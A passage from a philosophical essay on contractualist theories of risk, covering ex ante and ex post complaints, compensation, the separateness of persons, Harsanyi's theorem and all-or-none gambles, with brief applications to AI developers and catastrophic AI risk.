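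It doesn't follow that a regulator should approve all fifty releases at the start. The 39.5 percent figure assumes that the risks are independent. If the only danger were one hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe at the first release or never, the total risk would be 1 percent, and a safe first release would show that the rest were safe too. A near miss might show that the risk was much higher than 1 percent. So the developer has to justify the series on what it knows now, and justify each release again at the time. If the plan is acceptable only because the developer could stop after a near miss, each person's prospect also depends on how likely the developer is to stop.

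## Views that weigh both prospects and outcomes

The ex ante view permits you to unplug the phone to avoid learning which labourer will hit the mine, and the ex post view requires us to withhold a flu vaccine that almost everyone would want. Several contractualists have tried to avoid both results, either by giving weight to both a person's prospect and what happens to her, or by using prospects in some cases and outcomes in others.

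### Objecting to the risk as well as the harm

Suikkanen starts from the ex post view and adds a new kind of complaint. Besides objecting to the harms they suffer, people can object to having had to live under a risk, even if nothing came of it. He borrows an example from Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008). Jones puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chamber, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can't complain of being shot, but he can still object to having been put at risk. If it fires, he can object to both the risk and the harm. Contractualists let a person add up her own complaints, so Smith's two combine into a stronger one.

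Under Vaccine 1, each child can object to losing the use of a leg and to having been certain to lose it. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can object to her death and to the 0.1 percent risk of it. Suikkanen doesn't assign numbers, but on Rüger's scale death is a loss of 10 and a paralysed leg a loss of 2. Suppose we measure a risk by its expected loss, multiplied by a weight w. The strongest complaint is then 2 + 2w against Vaccine 1 and 10 + 0.01w against Vaccine 2, so we should choose Vaccine 2 if w is more than about 4. A doomed child under Vaccine 3 has an even stronger complaint, 10 + 10w, because she was certain to die. Suikkanen can therefore distinguish the doomed from the luckless, which earlier ex post contractualists could not do.

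A weight above 4 is hard to defend, because it means that a child with a paralysed leg has a complaint of 2 about the leg and another of more than 8 about having been certain to lose the use of it. Smith's second complaint is plausible because Jones treated Smith's life as a toy, whatever happened next. It is much less clear what the child has lost through the certainty, beyond the use of the leg.

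The weight also has to change from case to case. The table applies the same method to the flu vaccine and to Rüger's 26 hostages in opaque boxes.

| Weight on risk | One million children | Flu vaccine | Opaque boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vaccine 1 | Withhold it | Save the person in the weak box |
| 5 | Vaccine 2 | Withhold it | Save the person in the weak box |
| 100 | Vaccine 2 | Withhold it | Let the person in the weak box die |
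| 11,000 | Vaccine 2 | Give it | Let the person in the weak box die |

No single weight allows us both to give the flu vaccine and to save the person in the weak box. At a weight of 11,000, an actual death hardly counts, and we get nearly the same verdicts as on the ex ante view.

Suikkanen could measure risks in some other way. He says that for any plausible set of verdicts, some version of his theory fits it. He regards this as a strength because ex ante contractualists can then no longer refute him with counterexamples. But if we choose the weight to match the verdicts we already hold, the theory can't help us when we are unsure of the verdict.

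His treatment of the trapped miner has a similar problem. He thinks we should rescue the miner when 100 others are at risk, because the trapped man can object both to dying and to being unable to rely on others' assurances of help. When a million are at risk, he thinks we should spend the money on safety instead, because each of the 20,000 who would otherwise die can also object to having lived under a serious risk. But the safety spending would lower each miner's risk by the same two percentage points in both cases, so it is hard to see how a miner's complaint about her own risk could get stronger as the workforce grows.

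### Asking whose complaint counts

Steuwer thinks contractualists have framed the dispute badly. A theory of risk is supposed to guide people who don't yet know the outcome, so it is puzzling to say that the theory is about outcomes. He suggests asking whose complaints we should consider.

Frick gives a full complaint only to someone we could identify, while ex post contractualists give one even to whoever the roulette wheel over California will select. Steuwer takes a position between them, which he calls objective ex ante contractualism. It discounts a complaint when the harm depends on real chance, but not when we merely don't know who will be harmed. The Californian who already has the fatal gene therefore has a full complaint, but the wheel's victim does not.

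If Vaccine 2 fails at random, Steuwer ranks it first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last. If it fails because of an undetectable gene, about a thousand children are already certain to die if it is used, so Steuwer ranks Vaccine 1 first and Vaccine 2 no better than Vaccine 3.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War, which Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. Pilots at an Allied air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them had flown one-way missions with more bombs and less fuel, the other half could have stayed at home, and each pilot's chance would have risen to one in two. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if nobody had known which planes lacked the fuel to return, even though each pilot would have had better odds and fewer would have died. Nir Eyal suggests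 instead that the plan was objectionable because the commanders would have been killing their own men rather than exposing them to enemy fire. Steuwer replies that he would still object if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders had declined to call the planes back.

If physics settles every event in advance, some children are certain to die under Vaccine 2 however it fails, and Steuwer's view becomes about as restrictive as the ex post view. He answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. An agent can choose to flip a coin, but not to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. At the level of things people can choose, coin tosses and traffic accidents are still matters of chance. This is reasonable for coins, but someone choosing a vaccine can't see a child's undetectable gene any more than she can see the force on a coin. Steuwer needs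 to explain why the gene counts as part of the child's situation and the force doesn't.

Zameska raises a different problem. The same risk can be a matter of chance or of ignorance, depending on when we assess it. Once someone has spun the chamber of a revolver, the bullet's position is settled, but a moment earlier it was open. Suppose random faults at the factory spoil one dose of Vaccine 2 in a thousand, and each dose carries a child's name. No child is doomed when we choose the vaccine, but about a thousand are by the time the nurses open the boxes. Because Steuwer accepts Frick's Decomposition Test, his view implies that the nurses should switch to Vaccine 1 if it is still available, even though nobody has learned anything new.

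He also faces a difficulty about numbers, because he would still have to spare Bob Johnson's leg if the roulette wheel killed ten Californians instead of one. He acknowledges that many people will find this hard to accept, and suggests that we may depart from contractualism once there are enough victims, just as many people who believe in rights would violate one to prevent a catastrophe. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* argues instead that we may add up some people's claims, and should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few.

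### Using different models for different cases

Steuwer notices that three common judgments form a cycle. We would give forty million Californians a vaccine that kills about ten of them to spare them all two months of limping. We would let Bob lose his leg rather than let the wheel kill ten Californians. And we would let all forty million limp rather than take Bob's leg, because no one's limp is nearly as bad as losing a leg. So we prefer ten deaths to the limps, the limps to the lost leg, and the lost leg to ten deaths.

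One could break the circle by treating the deaths differently, since the people who die from the vaccine took a gamble that was good for them, while the wheel's victims had nothing to gain. Walen (2020) argues along these lines in *Risks and weak aggregation*. Normally, if people know that an agent's choice will advance some people's interests and set back others', we should use the ex post model. But if everyone's claims align, or come close enough that those with conflicting claims ought to waive them for the others' sake, we should use the ex ante model.

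Steuwer doubts that the vaccine's permissibility depends on everyone gaining from it. He thinks we could still give it if a few people we couldn't identify were already immune and so had nothing to gain. Walen's provision for waiving claims seems to cover this case, because an immune person could reasonably accept a one-in-four-million risk to spare others a long limp.

Walen also argues that a government needs no new social perspective on risk when it only affirms that individuals may make certain choices. But when it regulates a problem that arises from many choices together, it should see itself as performing an act at a particular time and use whichever model suits that act.

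Between Vaccines 1 and 2, every child's interests favour Vaccine 2, so the ex ante model applies and we choose it. Between Vaccines 1 and 3, we know that the children's interests conflict, so the ex post model applies and we choose Vaccine 1. Their interests also conflict between Vaccines 2 and 3, which are tied on the ex post model. So Vaccine 2 beats Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 beats Vaccine 3, yet Vaccine 2 is no better than Vaccine 3. We could avoid this inconsistency by considering all three vaccines together. But then we would know that the children's interests conflict, and the ex post model would favour Vaccine 1. Adding Vaccine 3 as an option would therefore make us switch from Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, even though we would not use Vaccine 3 anyway.

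It is also unclear why a child who will die under Vaccine 2 has to waive her claim so that others can keep the use of a leg. If the reason is that the gamble was good for her beforehand, Walen is assuming that her prospects matter more than her death, which ex post contractualists deny.

### Judging how the agent acted

Lenman thinks contractualists are well placed to explain why it can be reasonable to accept the risk of a harm that nobody may inflict on us directly. He admits that "directly" is hard to define, especially if we doubt that the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it matters morally. On Suikkanen's account, Lenman lets people object after the event, but only to the action as the agent understood it beforehand. A child dying under Vaccine 2 would then have to accept that her doctors gave her the best chance they could, whereas one dying under Vaccine 3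 could object that her doctors knew it would not protect her. So Vaccine 2 seems to rank first and Vaccine 3 last.

Lenman's view has trouble with the size of the group. He asks governments to be more careful when some deaths are certain, so it is unclear whether he would let a government choose Vaccine 2 for a million children. Good intentions don't settle which risks are acceptable either, since a doctor who cares about every child still has to decide whether saving a leg is worth a 10 percent risk of death.

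Rahul Kumar, who takes the ex ante view, gives the agent's conduct a larger role. As Endörfer reports, Kumar distinguishes objections to what we stand to lose from objections to what it means to permit a certain kind of conduct. The second kind explains why nobody may point a gun with five of its six chambers loaded at another person's legs and pull the trigger, even if they fully compensate the victim for the injury. In Kumar's view, a principle that permits flying must require due care and give anyone harmed a claim to compensation. By the same standard, we may choose Vaccine 2 if we develop and test it carefully. Vaccine 3 would be open to both kinds of objection, since we would be knowingly abandoning a thousand children.

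Kumar has to say how much care is due, as Scanlon did with his transmission towers. Yunmeng Cai suggests that people can reject a risk whenever a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. That rules out careless maintenance of aircraft, but it doesn't settle whether to accept a small risk of death for a benefit we can't get more safely. To decide that, we still have to compare complaints, ex ante or ex post.

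### Compensating people who lose

Kumar's second condition needs defending, because on the ex ante view flying may be permissible even if nobody is compensated. Endörfer explains that people under the flight paths could reject uncompensated flying if compensated flying were available at about the same cost, since compensation improves their prospects. But he argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why the money should go to the people who get hurt.

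In Endörfer's version of the case, Jeb loses an arm to falling debris. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths and gain nothing from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for it. We could promise $500,000 to anyone who is injured, or pay everyone $0.50 in advance and give the injured nothing more. Either policy costs about $5 million and is worth $0.50 to each resident in expectation. If we raise the advance payment to $1, every resident who cares only about expected money will prefer it, and nobody will have an ex ante complaint when we refuse to help Jeb. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection, and it would indeed be callous to refuse Jeb help because he had already received $1.

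The ex ante contractualist can reply that money is usually worth more to someone who has lost an arm and can't work. If each dollar is worth three times as much to Jeb after the injury, the promise of $500,000 is worth $1.50 to each resident beforehand, although it still costs only $0.50. Endörfer says that we could make up for such preferences with a larger advance payment, say $1.51. But the same $1.51 could instead fund both the promise and an advance payment of $1.01, which together are worth $2.51 to each resident. Whatever the budget, the residents do better if part of it pays for the promise. Endörfer considers combining the two payments, but only for residents who are neutral about risk.

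Refusing to help Jeb is also a new decision, made when his injury is no longer a small probability. If 300 million travellers shared the $500,000, each would pay less than a fifth of a cent. Jeb then has by far the strongest ex ante complaint, and under the Decomposition Test we have to pay him, regardless of what he accepted earlier.

Endörfer replies to appeals of this sort with a dilemma. If our duty to help Jeb is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of forbidding less. If the duty is less generous, the callousness objection returns. But an ex ante contractualist can accept the generous duty without losing much, because her view still permits more than the ex post view when the harm is death, as in most of the vaccine and building cases the two sides debate.

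Part of the objection remains. A duty to help Jeb because he needs it would apply equally if he had lost his arm in his own harvester, so it doesn't explain why he has a special claim on people who fly. On the ex post view, he could have objected to flying altogether, and the compensation answers that objection. The ex ante contractualist can say only that the promise was part of the best arrangement for everyone at risk. That explains why airlines should pay, but Jeb might reasonably feel that it doesn't address his complaint.

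Sharing gains in advance and paying compensation later therefore matter in different ways on the two views. On the ex ante view, a large enough advance payment puts Jeb in the same position as Bob, the city dweller who gains from traffic as well as running its risks. An ex post contractualist won't accept that payment as an answer to Jeb's injury unless it is close to what he has lost. She will permit flying if compensation leaves him with a smaller burden than travellers would bear without planes, and forbid it if compensation is so expensive that the people paying for it have the stronger complaint.

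### When the person who loses is dead

Robert Nozick defined full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been. No payment can do that for someone who has died. If the debris kills Jeb, an ex post contractualist can permit flying only if a ban would lead to at least as many deaths. Endörfer accepts this and says that perhaps we shouldn't route planes over homes, set speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths, or permit building work if we can expect a worker to die.

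He limits the restriction to foreseeable deaths, but he describes foreseeable harm in two ways that don't agree. He says that a harm is foreseeable when each of n people has about a one-in-n chance of suffering it, and also when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. If n people each face a one-in-n risk, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is only about 63 percent. For a one-in-a-million risk, it takes about 4.6 million people, not one million, to reach 99 percent. He thinks it callous to let people die for benefits that matter much less, but by his own standard we would have to choose Vaccine 1 and paralyse a leg of every child.

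The ex ante contractualist's argument for compensating the injured doesn't extend to the dead, because money is worth nothing to a person who has died, except that she may have wanted her family to have it. If she has nobody to provide for, she does best to take the whole payment in advance. Suppose each of the ten million residents would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for $10. Together they would receive $100 million, and the ten or so who died would have had $10 each. Giving Jeb a dollar was callous because it refused him help he could still use. Giving these residents $10 sounds even more callous, but nobody is refusing the dead anything they could use. The complaint has to be about exposing them to the risk at all, which is what Frick and Otsuka dispute.

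The intermediate theories also differ in how they treat payments in advance. On Suikkanen's view, $10 could offset a person's complaint about living under a risk, but not her complaint about dying. Steuwer could count the payment for someone who has a real chance of survival, but it would not answer the complaint of someone already certain to die. On Walen's view, the $10 might decide the case, because once flying improves everyone's prospects, their claims align and we should use the ex ante model instead of the ex post model. Kumar can't give a dead victim a claim to compensation for her own death, so due care alone would have to justify the risk.

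An AI developer with a compensation fund is in the same position. It can pay people who lose their jobs or are injured because of its systems, but anyone those systems kill will have benefited only from what the developer shared with them beforehand.

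## What the separateness of persons rules out

Survivors cannot use their gains to compensate someone who has died, and the separateness of persons is supposed to explain why that matters. Ex ante and ex post contractualists both appeal to this idea but draw opposite conclusions from it about Vaccine 2.

### One life and many lives

The idea is older than contractualism. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, finds it in a 1758 book by the Welsh philosopher Richard Price. Price thought that if justice consists only in promoting general happiness, there is no difference between giving one being a life with more enjoyment than suffering and arranging a society so that many people are totally miserable while a greater number are happy. He called such consequences "plainly shocking to our natural sentiments".

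John Rawls made the objection famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He agrees that each of us is "certainly free to balance his own losses against his own gains", but he thinks utilitarians extend this balancing to society as a whole. They imagine an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as his own and then satisfies them as fully as he can, so that "many persons are fused into one". Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

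Utilitarians can answer that they know society isn't a person. Steuwer grants this, and the objection is more convincing as a point about reasons. A dentist can justify a painful treatment to a patient by pointing to the years without toothache she will enjoy. If somebody else will enjoy them, the dentist has to give her some other reason, but a utilitarian adds up the pain and the relief the same way in both cases.

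Thomas Nagel imagines a parent with two children, one healthy and one painfully disabled. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child can get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) assigns rough values to the children's lives. In the city, the healthy child's life is worth 20 and the disabled child's 10. In the suburb, they are worth 25 and 9. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, although the healthy one has five times as much at stake.

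Now suppose there is only one child, who has an even chance of growing up healthy or disabled. The suburb offers her 17 on average and the city 15, so a parent who thought only of her would choose the suburb. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) use a contrast of this kind against prioritarians, who give a possible loss the same weight whether the possible gain would go to the same child or to another. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the weight should change, because a single person has a unity that lets us balance her possible gains against her possible losses. Otsuka later separated this criticism into two objections in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons*.

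Contractualists don't automatically reach Nagel's verdict either. If complaints depend only on what people stand to lose, the healthy child's complaint of 5 outweighs the disabled child's complaint of 1, and the family should move to the suburb. To agree with Nagel, a contractualist has to hold that a complaint is stronger when the person making it is badly off.

Philosophers have also used the separateness of persons to support very different theories. McKerlie (2020), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, points out that Rawls used it to argue for egalitarianism and Robert Nozick for a theory of rights. Nozick thought that sacrificing a person could benefit only other people, because there is no larger social being whose good it could serve.

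The writer C. S. Lewis went further. He observed that when two people have toothache, nobody suffers a pain twice as bad, and concluded that the universe never contains more suffering than the most that one person can suffer. Steuwer thinks this goes too far. Ex post contractualists face a similar problem, because they have trouble giving weight to a second death.

### Possible gains and losses in one life

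In *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (2012), Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, whose argument from full information counts against the ex ante Pareto principle, also examine what the unity of a life involves. In their example, ten-year-old Albert has impaired vision worth 0.8, on a scale where full sight is worth 1. Unless a stranger intervenes, a natural process is equally likely to restore his sight or damage it further. If the damage would leave him at 0.65, the expected value of his sight is 0.825, so the stranger does best for him by not intervening.

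In another version, the process will either restore the sight of a second boy, Bob, or damage Albert's. Bob starts at 0.8 as well.

| Who bears the risk and who may gain | Boy | If the process goes well | If it goes badly | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert bears the risk and may gain | Albert | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| | Bob | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Albert bears the risk and Bob may gain | Albert | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
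| | Bob | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In both versions, one boy ends up at 1 and the other at 0.8 if the process goes well, and they end up at 0.8 and 0.65 if it goes badly. Anyone who looks only at the pattern of well-being in each outcome must therefore treat the two versions alike. That includes utilitarians, prioritarians, and those egalitarians who care only about how unequal the outcomes are. It also includes an ex post contractualist who follows Rüger's rule about expected strongest complaints, because the strongest complaint in each outcome is the same size whichever boy makes it.

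Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think this is a mistake. When Albert might have gained, the stranger can tell him that she did the best she could for him. When only Bob might have gained, she has to tell Albert that she let him run the risk for Bob's sake, which is a much weaker justification. So for some sizes of loss, she may choose not to intervene when the chance of gain is Albert's but must intervene when it is Bob's.

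The ex ante view does distinguish the two versions, since Albert has no complaint where he might gain and a complaint of 0.075 where only Bob might. But Bob's complaint against intervening is 0.1, so under the strongest-complaint rule the stranger should still not intervene. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey suggest a "Competing Claims View", on which Albert's claim is stronger because he will end up worse off than Bob whatever happens. On this view, Bob's situation can strengthen Albert's claim only if the two boys' interests conflict.

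They also note that the case in which Albert takes the whole gamble is awkward, because if he is unlucky, he never receives the gain that justified the risk. Nothing then makes up for his loss in the way that relief from toothache makes up for a painful treatment. The gain and the loss are connected only because both were possible outcomes for him.

### Which reading each side needs

An ex ante contractualist must assume that the unity of a person's life extends to futures that never happen. If it does, she can tell a dying Clara that the risk and the benefit were both hers. On this reading, the separateness of persons forbids us to worsen one person's prospects for the sake of others unless someone else has even more at stake. Vaccine 3 worsens the doomed children's prospects in this way, while under Vaccine 2 each child bears a risk for the sake of their own expected benefit.

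An ex post contractualist applies the separateness of persons to the lives that people actually lead. After Vaccine 2 is used, the survivors' healthy legs do not benefit the children who died. Pointing out that each of those children might have been a survivor doesn't help, since that only describes a benefit that went to someone else.

Taken strictly, though, this rules out too much. If only gains a person actually receives can make up for her losses, we could not give Vaccine 2 to Clara even if she were the only patient, since she might die and gain nothing, and surgeons could not offer a risky operation that was clearly worth the risk. So an ex post contractualist needs a more limited claim, like that of Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, who do not object to gambles that one person takes alone or whose outcome everyone shares.

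The two sides disagree only about whether Albert's possible gain can still justify his risk once other people take similar gambles and we know that some of them will lose.

*In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that ignoring the unity of an individual does not entail ignoring the separateness of persons. If so, the ex ante contractualist can't derive her whole case for Vaccine 2 from separateness. Separateness rules out weighing Clara's death against harm to other children's legs, but the contractualist also needs a claim about unity to say that Clara's own chance of a healthy life compensates for her risk of death. Frick's single-child argument is meant to establish that claim.

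The ex post contractualist has the opposite problem. By refusing Vaccine 2, she protects the children who would die for the sake of the others' legs. But before the injections, each guardian is thinking of one child who may live or die, and the ex post contractualist treats those two possible futures as if they belonged to different children with competing claims. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018) hold in *Equality versus Priority* that a theory of distributive justice must respect both the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons. Vaccine 2 is a hard case because these two requirements seem to conflict.

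Nozick's version doesn't clearly favour either side. A follower of Nozick would ask whether Vaccine 2 uses Clara for other people's benefit, and it is hard to see how it does. But they might also ask whether Clara's guardian agreed to the risk, since a person with a right against certain kinds of treatment can object to a gamble that nobody asked her about, however good the gamble was for her.

In *Hypothetical choice, egalitarianism, and the separateness of persons* (2015), Keith Hyams proposes a weaker test for risks that people did not choose. Under this test, a disadvantage is worse if it results from a risk the person would have declined than if it results from one she would have taken. Hardly any guardian would decline Vaccine 2, so the children who die have a weaker objection than people who die from a risk they would have refused. An ex post contractualist can accept this, because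 a weaker objection to dying may still be stronger than any objection to losing the use of a leg.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi published a mathematical result that limits how far anyone can respect both outcomes and people's prospects without aggregating.

The theorem uses expected-utility theory, in which we give each outcome a number, called its utility, and rank gambles by the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences fit the theory and that society's do too. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent as well. It follows that society's utility u is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, which Mongin (1994) writes in the form

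u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n individuals, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and b is a constant.

The ex ante Pareto principle can replace Harsanyi's assumption about indifference if there is some change that everyone would welcome. Suppose everybody is indifferent between gambles P and Q, but society prefers Q. Add to P a tiny chance of the welcome change. Everyone now prefers the altered P to Q, so by the ex ante Pareto principle society must prefer it too. But a small enough chance can't outweigh society's preference for Q. So society must have been indifferent as well.

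So the value society puts on a gamble depends only on each person's prospect. If a fair coin decides which of two gambles to hold, each person's prospect is halfway between her prospects in the two gambles, and by expected-utility theory the value for society must also be halfway between its values for the two. A rule that always behaves like this has to be a weighted sum of people's prospects plus a constant, because any other rule would curve somewhere.

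A weighted sum permits letting one person die to prevent enough headaches, which contractualists want to forbid. If everyone has the same weight, saving a life counts for 10 and preventing a headache counts for 0.001, then preventing 10,001 headaches counts for more than saving Ann. Unequal weights would only change the number of headaches needed. So a contractualist who refuses to let Ann die has to reject either the ex ante Pareto principle or expected-utility theory as a guide to social choice.

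An ex ante contractualist might object that the utilities in the formula don't measure well-being. John Broome calls this "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism, according to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. It is a serious objection to deriving utilitarianism from people's preferences alone, but it does little to help her. She already compares vaccines by each child's expected well-being, so the theorem applies to well-being itself.

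An ex post contractualist rejects the ex ante Pareto principle. She could, for instance, value each outcome by how well off the worst-off person is and then average over the possible outcomes, which is consistent with expected-utility theory. In the case of the ten children, one of whom has an undetectable gene, the new vaccine would score 0 and Vaccine 1 would score 8, although the new vaccine offers every child a better prospect.

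### Tossing a coin for it

An ex ante contractualist keeps the Pareto principle, so she has to give up expected-utility theory for social choices. The best-known example of what this involves is in Peter Diamond's 1967 comment on Harsanyi's article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*.

Two people, A and B, have equally good claims to something that we can't divide. We can give it to A, or we can toss a coin. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake". But since we are indifferent between A's having the thing and B's having it, expected-utility theory implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving it to A. This follows from the independence axiom, under which our preference between two gambles doesn't change when we mix each of them with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

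The table shows the complaints when giving the thing to B outright is also an option. Getting it is worth 1 and going without is worth 0.

| Option | A's prospect | B's prospect | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give it to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

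On the ex ante view, the toss is better than either gift, and this breaks the independence axiom. On the ex post view all three options are tied, since someone goes without in each of them, and a utilitarian also finds them equal. (Diamond compared only the toss with the gift to A. With just those two options, A would lose 0.5 by the toss and B would lose 0.5 by the gift, so the ex ante complaints are tied as well.)

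*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's prospects are inconsistent with the independence axiom, so the conflict doesn't depend on how contractualists measure complaints.

One can try to save the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Broome has argued that going without after a fair toss may be a different outcome from going without because nobody considered you. *Fairness and risk attitudes* finds some truth in this reply, but leaves open whether the outcomes can be redescribed without contradiction. Even if they can, the reply wouldn't help a contractualist who opposes aggregation. If unfair treatment makes B's life go worse, we can include it in her utility, and then both of Harsanyi's conditions hold and social welfare is again a weighted sum of individual utilities. If it matters to society without making anyone's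 life worse, the ex ante Pareto principle will sometimes fail, because a fairer option may be better overall but worse for everybody.

According to Epstein and Segal's *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), Harsanyi argued in his 1975 reply to Diamond that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. There is a puzzle about when to stop holding them. Suppose the coin has landed in A's favour. Under Frick's Decomposition Test, we must be able to justify giving A the good now, when B's chance has fallen to zero. Another toss would again reduce the strongest complaint from 1 to 0.5, so the rule seems to require one, and then another after that.

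The ex ante contractualist cannot deny B a second toss just because she has already had a fair chance. Rosa, whom the doctors drew in the medical lottery, had a fair chance too, and the test is supposed to free her. The difference must be in what the others stand to lose. A would lose as much by a second toss as B would gain from it, so the earlier toss can reasonably settle the matter between them. If the doctors release Rosa, nobody else loses anything like a life.

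Epstein and Segal drop the independence axiom but keep a strong version of the Pareto principle. They also require society to prefer a coin toss between two equally good options to either option itself whenever some people favour one and some the other. With some technical conditions, these requirements lead to formulas that multiply people's prospects as well as adding them. With two people, for example, we could value an option at (1 + A's prospect) × (1 + B's prospect). Either gift then scores 2, and the toss scores 2.25. Such formulas can still let many small gains outweigh one large loss, so dropping the axiom allows a ban on aggregation but does not require one.

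The strongest-complaint rule departs from expected-utility theory even where there is no risk. Suppose option X gives three people 0, 2 and 4, option Y gives them 2, 4 and 0, and option Z gives them 4, 0 and 2. Between X and Y, we choose X, because the third person would lose 4 under Y and nobody would lose more than 2 under X. By the same reasoning, we choose Y over Z and Z over X. These choices form a cycle, but expected-utility theory requires a consistent ranking. An ex post contractualist who measures complaints by losses therefore violates both of Harsanyi's conditions. She can satisfy expected-utility theory only by valuing each outcome without regard to the alternatives, as the rule about the worst-off person does.

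Contractualists may not mind this much. Harsanyi requires society to rank gambles as one rational individual would, and Rawls objected that utilitarians extend the principle of choice for one person to society as a whole. Someone who takes the separateness of persons seriously has some reason to doubt that society must have a single consistent set of preferences. That reply works less well against the argument from full information, which relies on much weaker assumptions than expected-utility theory and applies to the individual official who has to choose a vaccine.

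## Risks that kill everyone or no one

The argument from full information doesn't apply to a risk whose outcome everyone shares, because nobody can gain from a policy that kills somebody else. Many people who worry about advanced AI fear a disaster of this kind, which would kill everyone if it happened. Whether contractualists treat such a risk differently from the risks of vaccines and roads depends on how they measure complaints.

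### One gamble in three versions

Ten people can each have a life worth 8 for certain. Alternatively, we can take a gamble on their behalf that gives each of them a 90 percent chance of a life worth 9 and a 10 percent chance of death, which is worth 0. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, to each person. It comes in three versions:

- Exactly one of the ten will die, and we can't tell which.
- Each person's risk is independent of the others'.
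- Either all ten will die or none will.

The expected number of deaths is one in every version. The table shows the strongest complaints against gambling and against playing safe on three views. On the discounted ex post view, we reduce a victim's complaint by the chance that there will be no victim. We don't do this on the undiscounted view, which Zameska describes.

| Version | Chance that someone dies | Ex ante | Ex post, discounted | Ex post, undiscounted |
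|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one dies | 100 percent | 0 against gambling, 0.1 against safety | 8 against gambling, 1 against safety | 8 against gambling, 1 against safety |
| Independent risks | 65 percent | 0 against gambling, 0.1 against safety | 5.2 against gambling, 1 against safety | 8 against gambling, 1 against safety |
| All or none | 10 percent | 0 against gambling, 0.1 against safety | 0.8 against gambling, 0.9 against safety | 8 against gambling, 1 against safety |

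On the ex ante view, we should gamble in all three versions. On the undiscounted ex post view, we should not gamble in any of them, and on the discounted ex post view, we should gamble only in the third. The 0.8 in the last row is a tenth of the 8 that each person would lose by dying. The 0.9 is nine-tenths of the 1 that each person would miss out on if we didn't gamble, since the gamble would have benefited them only if it had gone well.

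So when everyone will share the same fate, ex ante contractualists agree with ex post contractualists who discount and disagree with those who don't. The familiar dispute between prospects and outcomes matters much less here than the dispute about discounting. These verdicts follow from the rules that Otsuka, Rüger and Zameska describe, but none of them has published these results about this gamble.

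The agreement doesn't depend on the numbers. Suppose a gamble will make either everybody better off or everybody worse off, and is good for each person in expectation. Even for the person who would lose most if it went badly, the possible gain is greater than the possible loss when each is discounted by its probability. Her discounted complaint against playing safe is therefore stronger than anyone's discounted complaint against gambling, and the strongest discounted complaint against playing safe is at least as strong as hers.

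The discounted view therefore violates Steuwer's principle that we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected losses and differ only in how those losses are distributed across the possible outcomes. A defender can answer that contractualists have to justify their actions to people, not to an expected number of deaths. In the first version, the person who dies can point to nine others who gained from the policy that killed her, but in the third version nobody could do this in any possible outcome.

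### Why discount at all?

A contractualist could forbid all-or-none gambles by refusing to discount complaints by their improbability, but this has a serious drawback. If Clara were the only child with the virus, a contractualist who never discounts would have to paralyse her leg to spare her a 0.1 percent risk of death, since her possible complaint of 8 is greater than her certain complaint of 2. Aviation raises the same problem. *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022) gives the example of a new flight path that creates a small risk of a fatal crash on an island.

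Refusing to discount for probability isn't always cautious, either. Suppose the all-or-none gamble had a 99 percent chance of killing all ten people and a 1 percent chance of raising the value of each life from 8 to 17. Each person could lose 8 by gambling, or miss a gain of 9 by playing safe. A contractualist who ignores probabilities would have to gamble, although the gamble's expected value to each person is only 0.17, compared with 8 for playing safe. This matters for AI because some people expect its benefits to include much longer lives, which could be worth more than the lives we would be risking.

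The discounted view has its own problem when people share the danger but not the benefits. Suppose only one person will rise to 9 if the all-or-none gamble goes well, and the other nine will stay at 8. The strongest discounted complaints are still 0.8 against gambling and 0.9 against safety, so on Rüger's rule we should still gamble. Nine people would then run a 10 percent risk of death for someone else's small benefit. On the ex ante view, each of the nine has a complaint of 0.8 against gambling and the tenth has a complaint of only 0.1 against safety, so we must play safe. Ex ante contractualists protect people better here because they compare each person's risk with that person's own possible gain.

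### Disasters with survivors

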